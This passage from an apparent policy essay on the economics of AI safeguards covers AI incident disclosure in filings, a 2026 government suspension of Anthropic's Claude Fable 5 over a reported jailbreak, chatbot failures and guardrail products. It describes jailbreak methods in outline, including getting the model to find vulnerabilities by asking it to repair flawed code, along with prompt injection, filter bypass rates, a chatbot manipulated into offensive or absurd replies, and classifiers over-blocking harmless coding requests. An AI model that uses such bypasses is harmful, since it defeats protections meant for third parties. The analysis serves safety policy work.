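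Warnings about cyberattacks and weapons, the category closest to the worst jailbreak harms, spread especially fast. One company disclosed this risk at the end of 2022, and 45% did by the third quarter of 2026. Investors therefore know such misuse is possible, but they can't learn from a general warning whether it has happened at a particular company. In April 2026, hackers exploited Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, including Sephora's. Meta had already warned in its filings about attacks on its AI systems. It reworded the passage in its next filing but added nothing about that type of risk.

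Most misuse incidents are also missing from the comparison. Allmendinger and colleagues could match 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents to filings. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, which means they matched about 4% of the recorded misuse, compared with about a third of all other incidents. For 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the records did not identify who had provided or deployed the AI system.

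The study also excludes private companies. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic is also among the companies with the most. The study therefore leaves out much of the misuse that jailbreak safeguards are meant to prevent. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, OpenAI and Anthropic disclose less about their finances and operations than listed competitors.

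Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, applied a stricter test. They looked for filings made within a year of an incident that identified the incident itself or reported a legal consequence of it. Their table of exclusions shows how quickly incidents drop out before investors could read about them:

| Stage | Incidents remaining |
|---|---|
| Recorded in the AI Incident Database, 2019–2026 | 1,389 |
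| Record names an organization, not just an individual or a generic group | 991 |
| Researchers could identify the organization with confidence | 591 |
| Organization is a listed company within the study's scope | 307 |
| Company's filings report the incident or a legal consequence | 7 |
| Company's filings identify the incident itself | 4 |

The seven disclosures mostly involved large losses for the company or formal legal action. They included impacts of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business. Most of the other 300 incidents coincided with some general language about AI risk, but that language covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved in only 84 cases.

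The two studies' headline figures, 50% and 2.3%, differ because Allmendinger and colleagues accept a general warning as disclosure. When they counted incidents that the company itself reported, they also found fewer than 2%.

None of this proves the companies broke the law. A single incident may be too small to matter to Alphabet's investors even if it seriously harms its victims.

### When an identified company has to answer

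Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as a driver-assistance system that crashes a car, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers conclude that companies tend to disclose risks when someone can hold them to account. The victim of a crash can sue, whereas the public has no obvious claim over disinformation. The study did not measure costs, so some undisclosed incidents may have been expensive.

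Fraud is a closer comparison to jailbreak misuse because a criminal uses the AI system and someone else suffers the loss. Companies missed 42% of fraud incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this partly to US law, which largely protects platforms from liability for what others post. When companies had not disclosed the risk of fraud beforehand, they added it after 25% of incidents, compared with 9% for all types of risk. The researchers think companies add it once outside pressure reaches them.

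Knowing which company is responsible is not enough to create that pressure. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that 48 had a recorded public response, such as an acknowledgment from the developer or deployer. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses even though a major technology company had both built and deployed the system. The strongest demands for legislation followed incidents with no known developer, mostly deepfakes.

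Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that harmed organizations received more substantial responses than harmed individual users. A company that loses data in a jailbreak-assisted attack might therefore get a more substantial response from the model's developer than an ordinary fraud victim would. But forty-eight cases are too few to be sure, and the database's editors began tagging responses only in 2023.

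These findings weaken the case for relying on better attribution alone, because identifying a company makes little difference if nobody can impose serious consequences on it. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute some companies' changes to outside pressure from regulators, courts and the press. For example, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

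### Share prices after AI failures

An event study estimates how much investors think a piece of news will cost a company. Researchers predict how the company's share price would have moved without the news, usually from the movement of the wider market, and compare that prediction with the actual change.

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The companies lost value on average, small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures had a larger effect than earlier ones. Failures of accuracy reduced value the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Investors therefore seem to react most when a product works badly for the people using it. A jailbroken model may still work well for its paying customers, so this ranking gives developers little reason to fear that their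 share price will fall sharply after misuse that harms outsiders.

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found a much larger effect. Five US financial companies lost an average of 21% of their value in the short term, beyond what normal market movements would explain. With so few companies, one or two very large losses could account for most of that average. Financial companies' customers may also be unusually sensitive to a loss of trust.

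Both results suggest that investors punish companies for AI failures, as they did for software flaws in Telang and Wattal's study. But neither study isolates jailbreaks or compares companies that disclosed a problem themselves with companies that outsiders exposed. Without that comparison, researchers cannot separate the cost of disclosing misuse from the cost of allowing it.

### Whether disclosure is punished or builds trust

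The Takshashila Institution claims that markets punish disclosure, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe one way this could happen. Developers like to boast that their models withstood outside attacks, so admitting that a universal jailbreak worked would damage their reputation. A developer may therefore understate how serious the jailbreak was.

On the other hand, a developer that publishes a case shows that it monitors its models and acts on what it finds. Anthropic also argued in its announcement that the abilities attackers had used make Claude crucial for cyber defense, so news of misuse can advertise how capable a model is. Such news may reassure a company shopping for security tools, but it rewards the developer for detecting misuse and having a powerful model, not for safeguards that would have stopped the attack at the start.

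Advance warnings may soften investors' reactions. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues that found smaller share price reactions to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. A company can get this benefit by adding a general sentence to its annual report, without publishing any cases of misuse or improving its safeguards.

Companies have also sometimes paid penalties for staying silent. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of user data. A year earlier, Altaba, formerly Yahoo, had agreed to pay $35 million for failing to disclose a data breach. The US securities regulator, not customers, imposed both penalties. The law is also more lenient toward a company that says nothing than toward one that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Private investors generally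 can't sue over a pure omission, though the regulator can still act.

Little evidence therefore supports the claim that disclosure is ruinous or the claim that customers reward it. Even a small expected penalty would keep most developers quiet if they expected no reward for disclosing. A duty to disclose would remove the advantage of staying silent, and some evidence suggests that such duties improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

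If Anthropic were listed on a stock market, researchers could compare how its share price moves when it discloses misuse itself with how it moves when outsiders reveal the misuse first. They still could not measure the effect of misuse that nobody detected or that the company kept to itself.

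## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

Developers rarely lose business over misuse in a way that outsiders can measure. But in June 2026, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, went off the market for almost three weeks because of a reported jailbreak. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on safeguards, because the penalty was sudden and we can compare what Anthropic did before and after it. Since the US government imposed the penalty, not customers, we can learn from the episode how a developer responds to losing a product, but not whether the market would ever force a developer to withdraw one.

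### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Fable shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, a cyber defense program. Fable's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

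Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities that it should have refused to look for. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials on Thursday, June 11. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* cites a Politico source who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and that Jassy's concerns covered the most capable models in general.

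Amazon's motives are hard to judge. It had committed $13 billion to Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, and it runs much of Anthropic's computing, but it also sells its own models.

Officials spent much of Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three calls that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. The two sides disagree about how much opportunity the company had to respond. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused".

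The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had intended this result.

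Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license. The department had often sent such letters about selling chips to China, but one covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

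On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic regards the jailbreak as minor. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the jailbreak Amazon demonstrated gave attackers no ability they couldn't get from other models.

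Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic did choose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

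Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so an attacker could also use this behavior to find weaknesses in other people's software.

About 100 security professionals, including employees of Nvidia, Adobe and Google, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organized it. The signers argued that Anthropic's best models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of how much defenders wanted Fable than of how serious the jailbreak was.

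The administration has published little to support its view. Anthropic received a letter without specifics and heard the evidence only verbally. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same technique. The basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic replied that officials had never mentioned it in their conversations. If the officials were right, their hurry is easier to understand, but a hostile group's use of the technique would not make it more powerful.

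Officials could also have worried about what else the technique might unlock. thezvi, who opposed the order, compares this argument to worrying about a bear that has left its cage and so far eaten only two flowers. He proposes testing this concern on real software with a flaw that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Researchers would check whether the technique helped someone using Fable do better than people using the other two models.

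Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it is a weaker test than this one. It supports Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated, but it can't rule out that the technique would have revealed more on harder software.

### An existing quarrel with the administration

The jailbreak may not fully explain the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a conflict that began months earlier. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's decision to consult Moussouris, whom an official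 called a "radical Democrat", may have made matters worse in June.

Anthropic's publicity may also have contributed to the withdrawal. The company had described Mythos as too dangerous for a broad release and then promoted the safeguards that made Fable suitable for one. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. If he is right, a competitor could reduce its risk of a similar order by saying less about how dangerous its models are, without changing its safeguards.

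### The new classifier and the safety margin

Anthropic worked with the government while training a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department forced the withdrawal of a model whose original safeguards its own researchers considered strong.

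Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure shows that Anthropic could block the technique. But the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so her second prediction was right.

Even before the order, Fable had an unusually wide safety margin, made up of requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic believes that Amazon's technique fell within this margin and that the margin therefore worked as intended.

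A wide margin also gives outsiders more to breach. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report without any jailbreak, because their developers didn't block that request. Anthropic lost its product because Fable sometimes did what those models did routinely. If governments penalize breaches of the margin as harshly as breaches that reach dangerous abilities, a developer can reduce its risk of being penalized by narrowing the margin, which would leave those abilities less protected.

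Anthropic has since relaxed its rules. In Fable 5.1, it allowed vulnerability searches that cover most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests in November, and Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as the previous model's. Better classifiers may explain some of the change, but Anthropic would not have allowed vulnerability searches so soon if it had considered them dangerous in themselves.

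### Promises to the government

Anthropic's other measures reached beyond Amazon's technique. It opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable. It also promised the government four things:

- Officials will get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- Anthropic will notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks and share its reports on misuse before publication.
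- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry, and it is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models and to tell the government about malicious activity (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*). Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years.

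### What the suspension cost

Anthropic has not published how much revenue it lost or how many customers switched to a competitor. Customers had had access to Fable for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it, and those who needed a substitute could still use Opus 4.8. Uncertainty about Fable's return may have done more damage than the lost sales. In mid-June, prediction markets put the chance of it returning by July 1 at only about 55%, according to thezvi, so a business could not safely plan around it.

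The hypothetical developer that earns $20 billion a year would lose about $1 billion if an order stopped all its sales for 18 days. If the order instead suspended one model that earned a fifth of its revenue, and customers moved half of that spending to the developer's older models, the loss would be about $100 million, or 0.5% of annual revenue.

Kahn thought the order could make investors less enthusiastic about Anthropic's planned share listing. The company was worth $965 billion in its latest funding round, and it later prepared to list at up to $2 trillion. The suspension evidently did no lasting harm to its valuation, although fast growth could have hidden a smaller effect.

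The recorded complaints mostly came from people who wanted fewer restrictions. At launch, users called Fable's safeguards too broad, and the open letter said security professionals joked about them. After the model returned, Moussouris published a post titled *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* links the new false positives to the earlier complaints.

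Customers also disliked a less visible safeguard. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable to study and stop jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". It later let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention. Customer pressure thus worked against the stricter safeguards that the government was pushing for.

Amazon, which found and reported the jailbreak, complicates this division because it is also a market participant. It invests in Anthropic, supplies it and distributes its models. But Amazon is not known to have threatened to sell its stake or drop Fable from its cloud service, and Anthropic suspended the model only when the Commerce Department ordered it to.

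### The milder reaction to GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's next flagship went through a gentler process. On June 26, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and delayed the wider release at the government's request. *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the first users were vetted. The government reportedly had cybersecurity concerns similar to those it had about Fable. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

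If the wider release came on July 9, when OpenAI published the system card, the delay lasted 13 days, not much shorter than Fable's 18 days under export controls. The main difference is that OpenAI faced no legal order and never had to withdraw a product from customers.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Amazon had reported one narrow technique for Claude Fable 5. Forkast calls the difference in how the two models were treated a policy asymmetry, because the institute's jailbreaks may have been more severe.

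The difference has some reasonable grounds. The institute found its jailbreaks before the public could use Sol, which gave OpenAI time to respond. Sol may also have been less dangerous once jailbroken. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model could not carry out an entire attack on a well-defended target alone. Mythos, by contrast, was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattack exercises, so a jailbreak that fully unlocked Fable could have done more harm than one that fully unlocked Sol.

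None of this explains why a narrow bypass of Fable required an emergency order while broad bypasses of Sol did not. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is one possible explanation. Another is that officials had learned from the Fable dispute and preferred to negotiate before a launch. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

OpenAI also chose to start cautiously. It reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It also says they can inconvenience legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI probably did much of the work on these safeguards before the June 12 order, since its preview began only two weeks later.

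### Robust safeguards or quick repairs

Some developers could conclude from Fable's withdrawal that they can now lose a product over a jailbreak, and invest more in robustness. Others could conclude that they need to patch every reported jailbreak, regardless of severity. Which response is more profitable depends on what triggers a withdrawal.

Suppose the hypothetical developer would lose $1 billion from a withdrawal, and that strong safeguards cost it $200 million a year, as the 2026 classifiers would. Strong safeguards greatly reduce the chance of a serious jailbreak, but testers will almost always find a minor one. The probabilities here are invented:

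| What triggers a withdrawal | Yearly chance with weak safeguards | Yearly chance with strong safeguards | Expected saving from strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a serious jailbreak | 30% | 3% | $270 million |
| Any reported jailbreak | 100% | 90% | $100 million |

Strong safeguards pay for themselves only when the penalty depends on how serious the jailbreak is. If any report can trigger a withdrawal, the developer benefits more from preparing to fix jailbreaks quickly. Even with weak safeguards, cutting the suspension from 18 days to two would reduce the developer's loss from $1 billion to about $110 million.

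The standard officials applied to Fable is unclear. In late June, *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) summarized a Wired report that the White House wanted Fable to be impossible to jailbreak. Experts consider that unachievable, and a developer gains nothing by moving closer to a standard it can never meet. The government eventually accepted less, lifting the controls after Anthropic blocked one technique almost completely and agreed to cooperate more closely.

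Anthropic's new classifier fits the second response. The company built it to stop a technique it considered harmless, accepted more false positives to do so, and later allowed similar work. The promises of early testing and rapid notification fit the first response better, because they could uncover serious jailbreaks that nobody has reported. How much they improve robustness depends on whether government testers look for such jailbreaks and Anthropic fixes the ones they find.

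The penalty gives other developers little reason to invest in robustness. Google and xAI are not known to have faced a similar order over the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in their models. Those models may have weaker hacking abilities than Fable, which would justify some leniency. Even so, both companies could see that the developer that had to withdraw its model had much stronger safeguards than theirs.

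## What business customers buy to protect their brands

Businesses that deploy chatbots have a stronger reason than consumers to pay for safeguards, because their name is on the chatbot when it misbehaves. The model they rent comes with the developer's protections, and some businesses add a guardrail product, a filter from a separate supplier that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Their choices are evidence of which failures they will pay to avoid.

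### Three chatbot failures

In December 2023, a software engineer noticed that ChatGPT powered the chatbot on a Chevrolet dealer's website in Watsonville, California, and got it to write computer code. After his screenshots spread, other people joined in, and one got the chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Gizmodo Australia points out that the offer was not legally binding, so the dealer did not have to sell the car at that price.

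Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, estimated that several hundred dealers used its bots. It counted more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chat over one weekend and claimed to have "thwarted every attempt", according to The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*. The screenshots contradict this unless Fullpath counted only attempts to obtain the dealer's data, which it said the chatbot never shared. Futurism reports that Fullpath shut down the bot on the Watsonville site and released an update that bans pranksters. The Autopian tested Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the first posts, and they refused every question unrelated to cars.

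A month later, a customer of the parcel company DPD could not get its chatbot to connect him with a human. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that the chatbot swore and wrote a poem about its own uselessness at his request. His post about it got more than 25,000 likes, according to TechInformed. DPD blamed an error after a system update and immediately disabled the AI part of the chat. Four days after the post, the chatbot seemed to be back online. The visible harm to DPD and the dealer was ridicule and some time without a working chatbot.

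Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information without anyone trying to manipulate it. In November 2022, it told Jake Moffatt, who was flying home after a grandmother's death, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy excluded claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

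That is a trivial sum for an airline, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. If 10,000 passengers had each lost as much, the damages would have been C$6.5 million. A deployer therefore has a financial reason to care about accuracy even when nobody is trying to embarrass it.

A far larger loss also followed a factual mistake. In February 2023, Google's Bard chatbot got a fact about a space telescope wrong in a promotional video, and Google lost $109 billion in market value in a day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Investors were probably also worried about whether Google could keep up with OpenAI, so the error may account for only part of the fall.

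### What guardrail products do

A guardrail product works much like a developer's safety classifiers, except that the deployer decides what to block. CalypsoAI's platform is typical. SecurityWeek describes it as protecting against jailbreaks and prompt injection and detecting leaks of sensitive data. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, so that the model follows them instead of the user's.

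These products combine several functions, which differ greatly in how much they would hinder someone looking for help with a weapon or a break-in:

| Function | Failure it prevents for the deployer | Effect on a skilled person seeking weapons or intrusion help |
|---|---|---|
| Topic limits | A car dealer's chatbot writes code | Stops plain requests, but the person can use a general-purpose chatbot instead |
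| Offensive-language filter | A delivery company's chatbot swears at a customer | Almost none, because dangerous instructions can be perfectly polite |
| Data-leak prevention | Staff or a chatbot reveal confidential records | None, unless the deployer's own data is the target |
| Prompt-injection and jailbreak detection | An outsider takes control of the company's AI system | Stops some attacks, but only in this deployer's product |
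| Logging | Abuse continues unnoticed | Stops nothing at the time, but lets the deployer ban the user afterward |

Topic limits suit a car dealer's chatbot because customers ask about brake lights and service appointments, so the limits turn few of them away. A company that offers a coding assistant or a research tool cannot restrict topics that tightly without ruining the product, yet someone seeking serious technical help would prefer such a tool to a dealer's chatbot. Topic limits are therefore the cheapest and most reliable function on the list, but the least useful for the products most likely to be misused.

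None of the five would have prevented the Air Canada chatbot's error, because the chatbot stayed on topic, remained polite and revealed nothing confidential. Preventing the error would have required checking each answer against the airline's policies.

What a filter can protect against also depends on where a company installs it. Akamai sells a product that runs in employees' web browsers, shows employers how staff use AI, and blocks staff from sharing confidential data. Akamai claims that the product can also stop "even the most sophisticated jailbreak attempts" but gives no figures. Even if the claim is true, the product covers only the customer's own employees, so it can't stop a criminal who uses a private account elsewhere.

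### Test results and sellers' claims

A deployer can check some of these functions in an afternoon by asking its own chatbot to swear or to write code. It has to rely on published tests or the seller's claims to judge how well the chatbot is protected against skilled attackers.

F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) summarizes a test by Ying Su and colleagues of attacks that manipulate an AI system's moral judgment. The attacks succeeded 96.3% of the time against ShieldGemma, Google's freely downloadable filter model, and 88.6% of the time against Meta's Prompt Guard 2. They succeeded only 16.6% of the time against a strict version of Nvidia's Aegis filter, but it achieved this by labeling 69.3% of the samples "needs caution".

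A company using Aegis would have to decide how to handle requests that get this label. Blocking them all would keep the attackers' success rate low but could also turn away many harmless users. If the label is separate from "safe" and "unsafe", allowing them all would raise the attackers' success rate to about 86%, nearly as high as Prompt Guard's. The test result may therefore overstate how well Aegis would work for a company that needs to keep its customers.

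In F5 Labs' tests, only ShieldGemma did worse than the models it is supposed to protect, although F5 Labs draws that conclusion about the filters as a group. The same attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time against the most resistant model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 91.1% of the time against the least resistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompt Guard's result fell within that range, and Aegis did much better than any of the models.

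Su and colleagues did not test requests for help with weapons or intrusion, which could produce very different failure rates. Ordinary filters look for categories such as violence or crime, and F5 Labs notes that none of the standard categories covers a dispute about whether an action is morally acceptable. The high failure rates are therefore stronger evidence that filters miss requests their makers did not anticipate than that they miss the kinds they were built to catch.

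F5 Labs belongs to a company that sells guardrails and benefits when free filters look weak. Sellers also want their own products to look strong, and they have a lot of freedom in how they define success. Fullpath could claim a perfect record for a weekend when its chatbot was mocked nationwide. A high detection rate is equally uninformative without the false-positive rate for the same filter at the same setting.

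### What buyers are paying for

Large security companies have bought several guardrail businesses, and the prices indicate how much future demand they expect.

| Buyer | Company bought | Completed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | CalypsoAI | 2025 | $180 million |
| Check Point | Lakera | Last quarter of 2025 | About $190 million, net of cash |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | July 2025 | $650–700 million (earlier estimate, unconfirmed) |

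F5 disclosed the price it paid for CalypsoAI, and Frontier Enterprise's *F5 wraps up US$180M acquisition of CalypsoAI* reports that the deal closed. Check Point (2026) gives the price of Lakera in its annual results. Palo Alto Networks (2025) confirmed that it had completed its purchase of Protect AI, but the price range is only an estimate, which SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire AI Security Firm Protect AI* repeats.

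The two confirmed prices total $370 million. Each is close to the $200 million a year that narrow weapons classifiers would cost the hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue. This comparison only indicates scale, because a purchase price reflects many years of expected profit as well as staff and technology. The amounts were modest for the buyers. Check Point spent about seven times as much buying back its own shares in 2025 as it did on its acquisition, and F5 expected CalypsoAI to have no material effect on its revenue.

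Sales figures are harder to find. Cisco, which entered the market by buying Robust Intelligence in 2024, sells a guardrail product called AI Defense. Cisco (2025) reports more than 2,000 customers for a group of new and updated security products that includes AI Defense, so the number who bought the guardrail could be far lower. CFO Dive reports that Cisco's security revenue rose 14% to $2.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Cisco's chief executive credited demand for tools to monitor AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. But the company's total revenue grew faster, by 18%, so the security figure is weak evidence of strong demand for AI protection.

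Sellers' descriptions of their customers' worries give some indication of what those customers look for in a product. When F5 announced that it was buying CalypsoAI, CalypsoAI's chief executive, Donnchadh Casey, listed data leaks, unsafe outputs and compliance failures. Data leaks and compliance failures harm the deployer directly. "Unsafe outputs" could include help with a weapon, but it could equally mean a chatbot that insults a customer. Casey may have chosen worries that his product addresses, though he also had good reason to know what persuaded people to buy it.

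Deployers' reactions to public failures are more direct evidence, though from only a few cases. The dealers' supplier restricted the topics and banned pranksters, and DPD switched off its AI pending an update. These repairs were sensible for a car dealer and a parcel company, neither of which had any obvious reason to ask whether the underlying model could resist a skilled attacker.

### Filters in place of robust models

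A guardrail product can also let a deployer avoid paying for a robust model. Many of these products work with models from different developers, which Jim Carroll, who edits the trade publication Converge Digest, expects to appeal to businesses that don't want to depend on one supplier. The choice of model also matters less to the deployer's reputation, since the same filter applies to whichever model it picks.

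The savings can be large. According to F5 Labs, DeepSeek charges $0.87 per million tokens (words or word fragments) that its V4-Pro model generates, while Anthropic charges $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. F5 Labs ranks V4-Pro tenth of 31 models for capability but 22nd for security.

A deployer whose chatbot writes a billion tokens a month would pay DeepSeek $870 for the output or Anthropic $25,000. Adding a guardrail product to the DeepSeek model at a hypothetical $5,000 a month would still save more than $19,000. Some deployers would pay the difference for better answers. But one that considers both models good enough for customer service has little reason to pay for built-in robustness, as long as the guardrail prevents bad publicity.

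This makes it less likely that business customers will push developers toward better safeguards. They pay a filter company with money that could have rewarded a developer for making its model robust, and the filter protects only one deployer's traffic. An attacker can avoid the filter by using DeepSeek directly or downloading the open-weight V4-Pro.

### Harm to outsiders

The Air Canada ruling gives deployers a reason to prevent only a narrow range of the harms their chatbots could do. Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, and Moffatt also had to show reasonable reliance on the chatbot's answer. A stranger injured by someone who got dangerous help from a deployer's chatbot would have no such relationship with the deployer and would not have relied on the chatbot.

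That person would need a different legal argument. In any case, a ruling by a small-claims tribunal in one Canadian province doesn't bind courts elsewhere. For now, its practical lesson for businesses is to give their own customers correct information.

The safeguards deployers buy give outsiders some protection. Each chatbot with topic limits is one fewer place to get dangerous help, and logs can help investigators after an attack. But attackers can switch to a less protected model. A business can completely solve its brand problem while leaving the wider danger almost unchanged, as with the advertisers who objected to where YouTube placed their ads.

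### Whether the spending improves robustness anyway

Business customers could still improve worst-case robustness indirectly, because their spending can help fund research. CalypsoAI had raised just over $40 million before F5 bought it for $180 million, and that return should encourage investors to fund similar companies. CalypsoAI's platform includes automated red-teaming, which can expose weaknesses in any model a customer connects. Guardrail sellers also publish some of what they learn, such as Conley and Chang's attack tests from Cisco, and developers can use such results without buying anything.

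The growing use of agents strengthens this argument. A company whose agent approves refunds loses money if an outsider takes control of it, and a thief, unlike a prankster, will keep trying and tell nobody. A filter good enough only to prevent embarrassing screenshots would not protect that company. Security companies appear to expect demand for agent protection to grow. After buying Lakera, Check Point bought Cyata, which finds and controls the AI agents inside a business. SecurityWeek cites a press report that Check Point paid about $150 million for Cyata and two other firms, including $85 million for one of the others, so Cyata cost at most about $65 million.

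This work would help against weapons requests only to the extent that the two problems are similar. A prompt-injection detector can look for instructions where none belong, such as in the text of an invoice. But a person seeking help with a weapon gives instructions as an ordinary user, so a filter has to recognize that the subject is dangerous. That takes knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking, which a company that only wants to prevent improper refunds has no reason to pay for.

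## Whether outside testing lets buyers see robustness

Businesses buy filters instead of robust models partly because they can't tell which models are robust. Robustness is a credence good, so customers won't discover it by using a model, but testers can measure it by attacking the model. If outside testers published measurements that buyers trusted, developers could charge for protection that customers never notice in daily use.

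### What a useful rating needs

Buyers have had access to safety scores for years, but developers chose most of the tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) found that developers generally reported results on a narrow and idiosyncratic set of benchmarks. It cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Outside tests could be just as hard for buyers to use. For example, the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, reported results for five models without naming them.

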